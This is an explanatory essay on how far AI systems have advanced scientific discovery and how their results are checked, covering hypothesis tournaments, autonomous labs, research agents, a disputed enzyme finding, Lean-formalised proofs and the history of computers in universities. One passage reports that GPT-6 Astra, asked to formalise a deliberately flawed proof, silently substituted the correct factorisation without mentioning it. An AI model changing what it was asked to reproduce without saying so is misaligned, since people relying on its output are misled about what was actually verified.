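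People supplied little more than a library and the statement of each problem. EQP had needed a hand-written search rule and a simplified target, whereas Astra started from the conjecture as mathematicians had left it. But people had posed every problem and decided what would count as an answer, so this work is level 2, though few mathematicians could match its standard.

### Hypotheses that win arguments

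Co-Scientist, a system that Google built from its Gemini language model, proposes hypotheses about biology and medicine. It consists of several agents, each with its own job. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) calls the method "generate, debate, evolve", and *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes the agents that carry it out. The process has four steps:

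1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and generation agents propose hypotheses.
2. Reflection agents criticise the proposals.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs. Agents argue the merits of the two, and one wins.
4. Other agents combine and rewrite the hypotheses to improve them, and the new versions enter the next round.

In one test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of them worked against the cancer in laboratory cell tests, at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use. Its developers describe this validation as preliminary. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper about what claims AI-assisted work can justify, concludes that such evidence shows only that the system produced candidates with some laboratory support, in settings that experts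 guided. That seems about right, and it puts Co-Scientist at level 3, with people choosing the disease and doing the experiments.

The tournament involves no new observations. A hypothesis rises when a language model rates the case for it as stronger, but a strong case can be made for many ideas that turn out to be wrong. It therefore matters how well such a ranking predicts success, and one experiment provides direct evidence on this.

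Chenglei Si and colleagues first asked a language model for research ideas about language models. Their system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who read the ideas without knowing their source judged them more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a person or the model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports how the average scores changed between idea and finished paper.

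| What reviewers scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more effective than the experts' ideas before the experiments were run, at 6.00 against 4.83, and less effective afterwards, at 4.13 against 4.78. The final difference was too small to be statistically reliable, so the AI ideas, which came from a 2024 model, proved roughly as effective as the experts'. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess what the experiments will show, and they overestimated the AI ideas in particular. If experts can't tell beforehand which of a model's ideas will work, a tournament run by another language model may not be able to either, and somebody has to try the ideas out.

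### Machines that choose the next experiment

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, goes further than Co-Scientist by learning from the results of the experiments it proposes. It combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed that a treatment should help the cells behind the retina engulf debris, and it suggested experiments to find a drug that does so. People carried out the experiments on cultured cells. Robin analysed the results, revised its hypotheses and arrived at ripasudil, a drug that doctors already prescribe for another eye disease. It then proposed an experiment to find out how the drug worked.

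People chose the disease and did all the laboratory work, while Robin chose the process to target, the drugs and the follow-up. Robin's choices are level 3 and a modest form of level 4. Ghareeb and Chang describe Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a candidate treatment, and in the same abstract they call the approach "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate. The drug had an effect in cells, but much more evidence is needed to show that it saves anyone's sight.

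#### GPT-5 and 480 plates

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks removed most of the remaining handwork. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that its language model had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and nobody knows the best amounts. People set the goal of making a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram, and GPT-5 chose the recipes.

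Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed each recipe four times, left it to react for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then wrote notes on the results and designed the next round. People prepared and loaded the ingredients and made considerable changes along the way.

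| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted some ingredients after GPT-5's notes pointed to inconsistent measurements |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Afterwards, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Afterwards, improved the DNA and the cell extract |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and a paper describing the best recipe so far |
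| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Very little |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced a new way of scoring the designs |

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 for Olsen and colleagues' best 2025 recipe. By the paper's figures, a litre of the new mixture cost about 23 per cent less and produced 27 per cent more protein. People deserve some of the credit for the higher yield, because they supplied better DNA, a better extract and Olsen's paper just before round 3, when costs and yields both improved sharply. To find out how much GPT-5's judgement contributed, somebody would have to give the same 480 plates to an ordinary optimisation program or a team of biochemists.

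GPT-5 did show some chemical judgement. It designed the first round using only what it had learned in training. It also suggested several of the ingredients that mattered most in Olsen's paper before anyone showed it the paper. Nobody had to build it anything like Adam's model of yeast, which suggests that the knowledge acquisition bottleneck has eased considerably. However, the robots ran only one type of experiment, and GPT-5 received a single number measuring how well each recipe had done.

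#### Agents alone with an open question

Most research has no number like that. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips. They had to produce a paper, which the original authors marked.

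The agents did the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistics. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were much like the authors' own, but problems arose when the agents pursued them. An agent would test its most ambitious idea on a small, hand-picked dataset, get a weak result and switch to something safer. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and their own reviewing agent rejected the drafts in all fifteen rounds. They responded mainly by adding caveats and never rethought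 the project. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the markers had their own answers to the question and knew that a machine had written the work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the authors, expect AI's effects to be slow. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. The agents could run experiments at level 4 all week, but they were poor at deciding when an experiment had settled something and when a line of work deserved another try, which a supervisor spends years teaching a student.

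### Who noticed the repeats?

Scientists sometimes arrive at a question by noticing something odd, and Anthropic says that Claude has done this. In September 2026, the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked Claude to search a huge database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked on this for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, chose about 3,500 systems for further analysis and narrowed those down to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. While reading the DNA next to one of the genes, one agent noticed a pattern repeating at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature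 for earlier descriptions. The arrangement looked a little like CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as odd repeats in DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed the repeat arrays. Such software sorts sequences by features that people chose beforehand, so other oddities go unnoticed until an expert happens to look. Nobody had told the agents to look for repeats.

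People did the laboratory work, and the results so far are modest. The repeats produce small RNA molecules, both in data from an experiment published in 2022 and in bacteria that Anthropic's team modified. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* points out, so the claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a neighbouring gene.

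Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had found the system independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his account that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched its work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 data to identify the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he fears that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it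 had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

One of the two disputes here is about who was first. If Mestre's dates are right, people had found much of the system before Claude did but had not yet published it. That matters for credit, but two groups often make the same discovery. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system.

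The other question, which matters more for judging what AI can do, is whether Claude worked it out from the DNA. Yoon and colleagues say that the agent's transcripts show it examining the sequence directly, and that they found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model can spot repeats, but it doesn't rule out that something in training made the model more likely to pick out these particular ones, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. A cleaner test would use DNA that nobody had sequenced when the model was trained. Until someone runs that test, the case for an independent discovery depends partly on trusting Anthropic's account.

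### The easy problem and the hard problem

The Harvard psychologists Battleday and Gershman think that successes like AlphaFold show much less than people suppose. They define the "easy problem" of science as finding the best answer once somebody has specified the inputs, the outputs and how to score the result. The "hard problem" is coming up with that specification. In their view AI had solved only easy problems, and they compare this with the earliest use of computers, which was to do calculations too laborious for any human. If they are right, premise 4 of the argument from precedent is true, and AI leaves undone the same work that computers left undone.

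One of their examples is STAHLp, a program that "discovered" oxygen from two statements about mercury that chemists might have made in the 1770s. Its programmers gave it a notation in which substances react and combine, and a rule that no substance may turn into nothing. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier started with neither. Chemists around him did not think of air as something that could become part of a compound, and many thought that matter could dissipate. Lavoisier had to decide that air belonged in chemistry and that the weights before and after a reaction should balance, while STAHLp's programmers built in roughly these conclusions from the start. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had made the same complaint about BACON.

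According to Battleday and Gershman, a first-year graduate student trying to work out what to study faces the hard problem, just as a genius does. Researchers often return to it halfway through a project, when they realise they have been working on the wrong problem.

AlphaFold2, the Erdős proofs and the work at Ginkgo all fit this account, because people set the goal and decided how to score it, although at Ginkgo GPT-5 requested ingredients that were not on its list. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* similarly describes AI as searching "within a box that scientists define".

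Robin fits less well. Nobody gave it a formula for scoring treatments for blindness. It received a disease and narrowed it to a problem that a laboratory could work on, about how cells clear away debris. The agent that noticed the repeats had no definition of "unusual", and if Anthropic's account is right, it supplied one. In 2024 Battleday and Gershman wrote that AI could not take even the modest conceptual steps that graduate students regularly take. That now looks too strong. But their description of what makes the hard problem hard predicted the results of Kirgis and colleagues rather well, because those agents failed at the point where they should have reconsidered what they were doing.

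The best reply to the objection is that people pose scientific problems in stages, with each stage setting a question for the next. A government funds research on blindness, a laboratory chooses to study a process that fails in the retina, and a student picks a drug to try on it. AI systems have begun to take over some of the narrower questions, so people can still pose the problem while posing fewer and broader questions themselves.

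AI systems also take over a different kind of work from early computers. Early computers did work that a clerk could have done from written instructions, but nobody could have written such instructions for solving Erdős problem 126 or picking ripasudil. These choices used to need an expert, and a machine that makes them could save much more time than one that adds up waves. In a field held up by clear questions of this sort, as Kendrew's was by the search for heavy atoms, the easy problem is the one that matters. Battleday and Gershman's objection still mostly holds in fields that are short of good questions.

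### How far up the scale

| Level | Where AI systems have reached it | How reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Searching a given space | Protein structure, protein design, mathematics | High for the structures of well-studied protein families, moderate for design, low for the hardest mathematics but rising quickly |
| 3. Proposing hypotheses | Drug repurposing, genomics, research on AI | Some ideas work, but nobody can yet pick them out well without testing |
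| 4. Choosing experiments | Biochemistry with one type of experiment, cell tests of drugs, research on AI | Good when a number scores each result, poor in open-ended projects |
| 5. Choosing the question | Smaller questions within a topic that people set | One disputed case in genomics, and too few others to estimate a rate |

The ratings at levels 3 and 4 are based on a handful of projects, most of which were reported by their developers, and companies that build these systems have little reason to publish failed runs. The two studies designed to catch failures, by Si and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, both found them, but both studies were about research on AI. Nobody has run a comparable test in biology. Such a test would give an agent a laboratory's unpublished question and have the laboratory grade the answer.

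## How results are checked in simulation and in AI

Scientists have several ways of deciding whether to believe a simulation. They lose some of these when they use a learned model, and nearly all of them when an AI agent proposes a hypothesis. They then have to rely more on *checking*, which means establishing that a result is correct by proof, experiment, replication or expert review. If AI makes proposals easy to produce but checking them still takes a lot of work, scientists could have many more proposals to read without learning much from them.

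### Why scientists trust simulations

A simulation works out what a set of equations implies, usually because nobody can solve the equations exactly. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss distinguish two ways of checking one. *Verification* tests whether the computer solved the equations accurately enough, and *validation* tests whether the equations describe the real system.

Verification can work even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a gram of bacteria grows continuously at 100 per cent an hour, and a program estimates its weight after an hour by adding up the growth in short steps.

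| Steps in the hour | Estimated weight (g) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.594 | |
| 20 | 2.653 | 0.060 |
| 40 | 2.685 | 0.032 |

With this method, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error, so the remaining error should be about as big as the last change, 0.032. This problem has an exact answer, 2.718, which puts the remaining error at 0.033. A scientist could have estimated the error without knowing the exact answer.

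Real simulations are harder to check. Computers store numbers to a fixed number of digits, so small errors build up, and in systems such as the atmosphere a tiny error can grow until it makes the forecast useless. This is one reason scientists also compare the output with observations. Charney's team, for example, could compare its 1950 forecasts with the weather that followed.

In practice, scientists often test the equations and the calculation together by checking whether the output matches known facts. If it doesn't, they can't tell which of the two is wrong, and if it does, the errors may have cancelled out. However, they can still read the equations. A climate simulation of the year 2100 can't yet be checked against observations, but its equations include laws such as the conservation of energy, which physicists have good reasons to expect will still hold then.

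### What a learned model offers instead

AlphaFold2 does a lot of arithmetic but contains no stated theory of how proteins fold. Biologists trust it because it did well when tested on known protein structures that were not in its training data. Its confidence scores are also learned, so their reliability has to be tested separately.

A good test record can be strong evidence that a model is reliable. If a model gets 300 out of 300 test cases right, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent, since a model that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. This reasoning assumes that new cases resemble the test cases, so AlphaFold2's success on most proteins is weaker evidence of its accuracy on harder cases such as antibodies.

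Physicists are used to asking for more than a track record of success. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, point out that Newton's law of gravitation has one constant to measure, and that apples, billiard balls and the moon all give the same value for it. A theory that fits so much data with so few adjustable numbers probably describes something real. Large language models have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has a systematic theory of when training them will succeed, though Hansen and Succi accept that it often does.

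An agent's hypothesis starts with less support than either. Robin's case for ripasudil was only an argument until people tested the drug on cells. If an agent had proposed hundreds of hypotheses and laboratories had tested them all, scientists could use its success rate to judge how seriously to take the next one. No agent has a record like that yet, and a success rate in cell biology might be a poor guide to the agent's reliability in geology.

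### Did computers already make science opaque?

A machine is *opaque* when its users can't follow or explain the steps by which it reached a result. Philosophers were arguing about opacity before deep learning, and their argument matters for judging how far computing is a precedent for AI. If simulations were already opaque and scientists managed anyway, AI's opacity may not be a new problem.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) argues that simulation did bring something new. He calls a process opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that matters to whether the result is justified, and *essentially* opaque to humans if no human could know all of it. He argues that simulations are essentially opaque because they run through too many steps for any person or group to follow. Before the 1940s, theoretical scientists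 could not automate the path from a theory to its predictions, so people could follow every part of it. Theoretical scientists now depend on calculations that no human can go through, but most philosophy of science still assumes that humans do the knowing.

Frigg and Reiss deny that this needs a new philosophy. They argue that whether the computer solved the equations accurately is a mathematical problem, and that whether the equations describe the world is an old question that arises for any model. They compare an ordinary pendulum, whose equation people can solve, with one hinged in the middle, whose equations need a computer. The symbols for angle and momentum mean the same in both. If a mathematician found an exact solution for the hinged pendulum, the equations would still describe it in the same way.

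Humphreys replies that the opacity would be gone, because people could follow the path from the equations to the prediction. He seems right, and Frigg and Reiss concede that not knowing whether to blame the equations or the calculation is a new problem for models. But the opacity of a simulation is fairly mild. Nobody could follow all of EDSAC II's sums for myoglobin, yet a crystallographer could pick any one, redo it by hand and explain what it was for.

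Someone could redo any multiplication inside a neural network like AlphaFold2 and still have no idea why it was there. In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), Florian Boge contrasts such networks with simulations. People choose the terms in a simulation's equations to stand for things like temperature or pressure before the program runs. The numbers in a network stand for nothing in particular when training begins, and training then sets them automatically. So users may not know *what* the network has learned about the data. They may also not know *how* it reaches its answers, which is a problem with simulations too. Boge concludes that a network could lead scientists to a discovery long before they have the concepts to explain it.

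People can sometimes find out afterwards what a network has learned. Yoon and colleagues tried to do this by looking inside Claude for signals that respond to repeated DNA. Missing explanations are also not new in science. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But aspirin fits Boge's claim about understanding quite well, since trials showed that the drug worked without showing why. The lack of an explanation can slow later work, because chemists who don't know why a drug works have to test similar molecules, when they could otherwise often guess which ones will work.

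In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Eamon Duede asks what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning. They rely on a thermometer because people understand how it works and can calibrate it, and on an expert colleague because she has been trained, can give her reasons and will answer for her mistakes. A deep learning model has something in common with both, but nobody understands it as well as a thermometer, and it can't answer for its mistakes as a colleague can. Duede concludes that relying on it needs a new kind of justification.

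Scientists relied on instruments they didn't understand before AI. Galileo had no good theory of his telescope, so he persuaded people by pointing it at distant ships and buildings, which they could later see for themselves. This evidence was much like an AI model's record on test cases. His critics objected that an instrument could work on earth and still deceive people about the sky, and the same worry applies to AlphaFold2 and antibodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a recent view that simulations, too, are best understood as instruments.

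Biologists can calibrate AlphaFold2 as they would a telescope, because it does the same job every time. The comparison doesn't suit an agent that proposes both drugs and theories of dark matter. Such an agent is more like a colleague, and it will give reasons if asked. But the reviewers in Si's experiment found the reasons for AI ideas more convincing than the results later justified.

### When checking costs more than proposing

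In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Duede suggests a way round the opacity of neural networks. He discusses mathematicians who used a network to look for a connection between two ways of describing knots. The network pointed to a connection, which the mathematicians then proved themselves. They couldn't follow how the network reached its output, but this didn't matter because their proof didn't rely on it.

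An opaque result is still usable whenever somebody can check it independently, so the drawback of opacity is the work of checking. That work then limits the pace of research. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in ten is right. It will establish about one finding a month whether an agent gives it 20 hypotheses or 2,000. The agent can help by raising the share that are right or by reducing the work each test takes, but not by supplying more hypotheses of the same quality.

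Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, illustrates how much checking an agent's work may need (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of code to analyse data, and produces a report that links each statement to its supporting code or paper. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports and judged 79.4 per cent of them accurate.

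| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of analysing data | 85.5% |
| Claims about the published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine several results | 57.9% |

The percentages imply that only about 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations, so the true rate for interpretations could be between roughly 35 and 80 per cent. If it is near the measured figure, the weakest statements are also the hardest to check. Anyone can rerun the code behind an analysis or look up a cited paper, but judging an interpretation requires knowledge of the field.

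A report that is 80 per cent accurate may sound useful, but a conclusion usually depends on several statements. If it needs five, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So two-thirds of such conclusions would rest on at least one wrong statement. For all five statements to be right 90 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time.

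Real errors are often not independent. If an agent misreads one column of data, it may get three statements wrong at once, so errors cluster in some conclusions and leave others sound. If the five statements are always right or wrong together, which is the extreme case, the conclusion holds 80 per cent of the time.

The accuracy rates for each type of statement also suggest which type to check first. A conclusion might depend on three data analyses, one claim from the literature and one interpretation. At Kosmos's rates, and if errors are independent, all five would be correct about 30 per cent of the time. If an expert checks only the interpretation and finds it correct, the chance that all five are correct rises to 51 per cent.

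### Proofs that a machine can check

Checking a result takes much less work in mathematics. Somebody first *formalises* a theorem and its proof, which means writing them in the Lean language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Users still have to make sure that nobody has added an axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step.

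The kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can understand it, so we can know that a theorem is true even if its proof is opaque. A million-line proof that passes is about as secure as a ten-line one, whereas confidence in a chain of Kosmos's statements falls as the chain gets longer.

But Lean checks only what is in the Lean file. Somebody has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians care about, because a small slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. A paper written in ordinary language may also contain a different argument from the Lean proof that comes with it.

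Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily this happens. They took the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a wrong proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put their proof into Lean, it used the correct factors without mentioning the change. Lean correctly accepted the result, but this was not evidence that the original proof was valid.

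Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the equations can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker, by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof can't show the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Co-author Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs.

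Mathematicians can therefore be fairly confident that the theorem is true without knowing whether to trust the paper. If they want to use its methods on other problems, they have to work through the paper themselves.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). So many results at once are a good test of whether checking can keep up. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro. The company published Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more.

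Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports one for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 per cent. Both figures can be right, since many problems have several manuscripts, not all with Lean versions.

| | Results with a complete Lean proof | Other results |
|---|---|---|
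| Share of the main results | About 42% | About 58% |
| What Lean has checked | Every step of the formal proof | At most part of the proof |
| What people still have to check | Whether the formal theorem matches the original problem, and whether the paper's own argument is sound | The whole proof |

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal theorems matched the original problems. So even the formalised results needed people to check them, though that check is a much smaller job than refereeing a proof.

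Errors soon turned up in the written manuscripts of the other results. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

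These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that figure counts only the faults that people found and OpenAI acted on, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the full or partial successes it claimed amount to roughly 9 per cent.

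Progress since then is hard to measure. On 29 November, Infobae still put the formalised share at about 42 per cent, though it may have been repeating the October figure. Neither OpenAI nor its critics seem to have published a count of how many of the unformalised results experts have confirmed. Some manuscripts are hard to start checking. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

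The backlog is large, but it could be checked. If each of the 560 manuscripts without a Lean proof takes one mathematician a month to check, the whole set would take one person about 47 years, or a hundred people working on nothing else just under six months. Those people would have to be specialists in the right subjects, and they would get little credit for confirming somebody else's theorem. The model could also produce another batch of manuscripts while they worked.

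### How far AI can check AI

Having machines formalise proofs is the obvious answer to a backlog of them, and it has quickly become practical. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results, all with formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its Navier-Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

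AI can also formalise mathematics that people wrote. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that agents from the company AxiomMath turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Later proofs can build on these results, so formalising should keep getting easier.

Sometimes only a small part of the checking is left for people. In October OpenAI said that one of its models had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean theorem matched the problem and said within about two weeks that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page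 written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

Machines can help with this comparison too. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Navier-Stokes lemma matched its Lean version, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma they were worried about, and searching a whole paper without such a hint would be harder.

Formal checking also misses things that matter to mathematicians, such as whether the important steps in a valid proof came from someone else. According to Scientific American, experts who read the ten August results found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

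A proof-checking kernel can't settle questions outside mathematics, such as whether a drug works, but an AI reviewer can still reread the code, check the citations and look for gaps in the argument. Suppose each statement in a report is right 80 per cent of the time, and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. Then 93 per cent of the statements that pass are right, and a conclusion that depends on five of them holds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without the review. Even an imperfect reviewer could therefore save people a lot of work.

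That calculation assumes the reviewer can find mistakes the author missed. If both are copies of the same language model, they may misread the same column of data or rely on the same false claim from the literature, and the figure could stay close to 33 per cent. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the faults human experts found, so author and reviewer don't miss all the same mistakes. But where the literature doesn't contain the answer, as with a new drug, a better reviewer can only improve the list of things to test.

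Scientists don't always wait for a result to be checked. In October, OpenAI published a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim found that the proof removed several technical difficulties from his own work. The proof had not yet been checked, and Kim didn't know whether anybody understood it.

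## How fast computers changed science, and which delays AI shares

The decades-long delays cited in the argument from precedent occurred mostly in factories and offices, and universities had shorter ones. To judge how long AI will take to change science, we need to know what delayed scientists' use of computers and whether the same things will delay their use of AI.

### The slow factories

Paul David's 1990 comparison of computers with dynamos depends on how factories were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many owners who switched to electricity at first only replaced the engine with a large electric motor. This brought little advantage, as the technology publisher O'Reilly also notes in an account of how AI might spread. The big gains came once owners gave each machine its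 own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done and put up simpler buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to do this, so the change took decades.

David was explaining output per worker across the economy, not how soon a computer would let a physicist publish something that would have been impossible without one. Many laboratories also had less to rebuild than a factory did. Kendrew's group, for example, kept its crystals and X-ray cameras and did the calculations on EDSAC.

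### What happened when a computer reached the campus

Aldighieri and Malpassi measured how computers affected research in a working paper from April 2026. They listed 2,200 computers installed at 184 American universities up to 1971, using 82 surveys from the period and university archives. They then searched the text of several million papers for phrases such as "digital computer". Early users commonly mentioned the machine in their papers, so these phrases are a good guide to who had one.

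Similar universities got computers years apart, often because of chance differences in funding. New York University got a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958, when the manufacturer donated one. Using a computer elsewhere was rarely practical. Several universities used a computing centre in Los Angeles by telephone or mail, but records from Oregon State show that outside institutions had less than an hour a day to send data, and researchers had to travel to the centre to fix their programs. The universities still waiting for a computer therefore give some idea of what would have happened at the others without one.

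Comparing universities with and without computers could still mislead, because a university that could afford a computer might also have been hiring more professors. So Aldighieri and Malpassi added a second comparison, between subjects that had relied on hand calculation in the early 1940s and subjects that had not. Suppose one university installs a computer and another has to wait, and the number of papers grows over the next ten years as follows.

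| | Calculation-heavy subjects | Other subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a computer | +40% | +20% | 20 points |
| University still waiting | +15% | +10% | 5 points |

Extra money for the whole university would raise both figures in the top row, and a national boom in physics would raise the first column in both rows. Neither explains why the gap is 15 points wider at the university with the computer, so those 15 points are the method's estimate of the computer's effect. Economists call this a triple-difference design.

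The real estimates, ten years after installation, were these.

| Calculation-heavy subjects relative to others | Physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | +15% | +10% |
| Citations per paper | +22% | +32% |

Papers that mentioned computers appeared as soon as the machines were running. After ten years, a university was publishing about 25 more of them a year than it otherwise would have, equal to roughly 10 per cent of its output.

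Aldighieri and Malpassi found no clear effect in the life and health sciences, which adopted computers more slowly. This is weak evidence that computers did nothing for biology, because the comparison relied on how much calculation a subject involved before 1945 to predict who would use computers later. Few biologists had done much calculation by then, so it barely predicted their later use of computers.

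The triple difference also leaves out any effect of computers that all subjects shared, so Aldighieri and Malpassi estimated each subject's gain separately. Subjects near the top of the ranking for early calculation published about 31 per cent more papers, each with 51 per cent more citations. Near the bottom, the gains were 17 and 24 per cent. These larger figures may include some growth that universities would have had anyway, which the triple difference was meant to remove.

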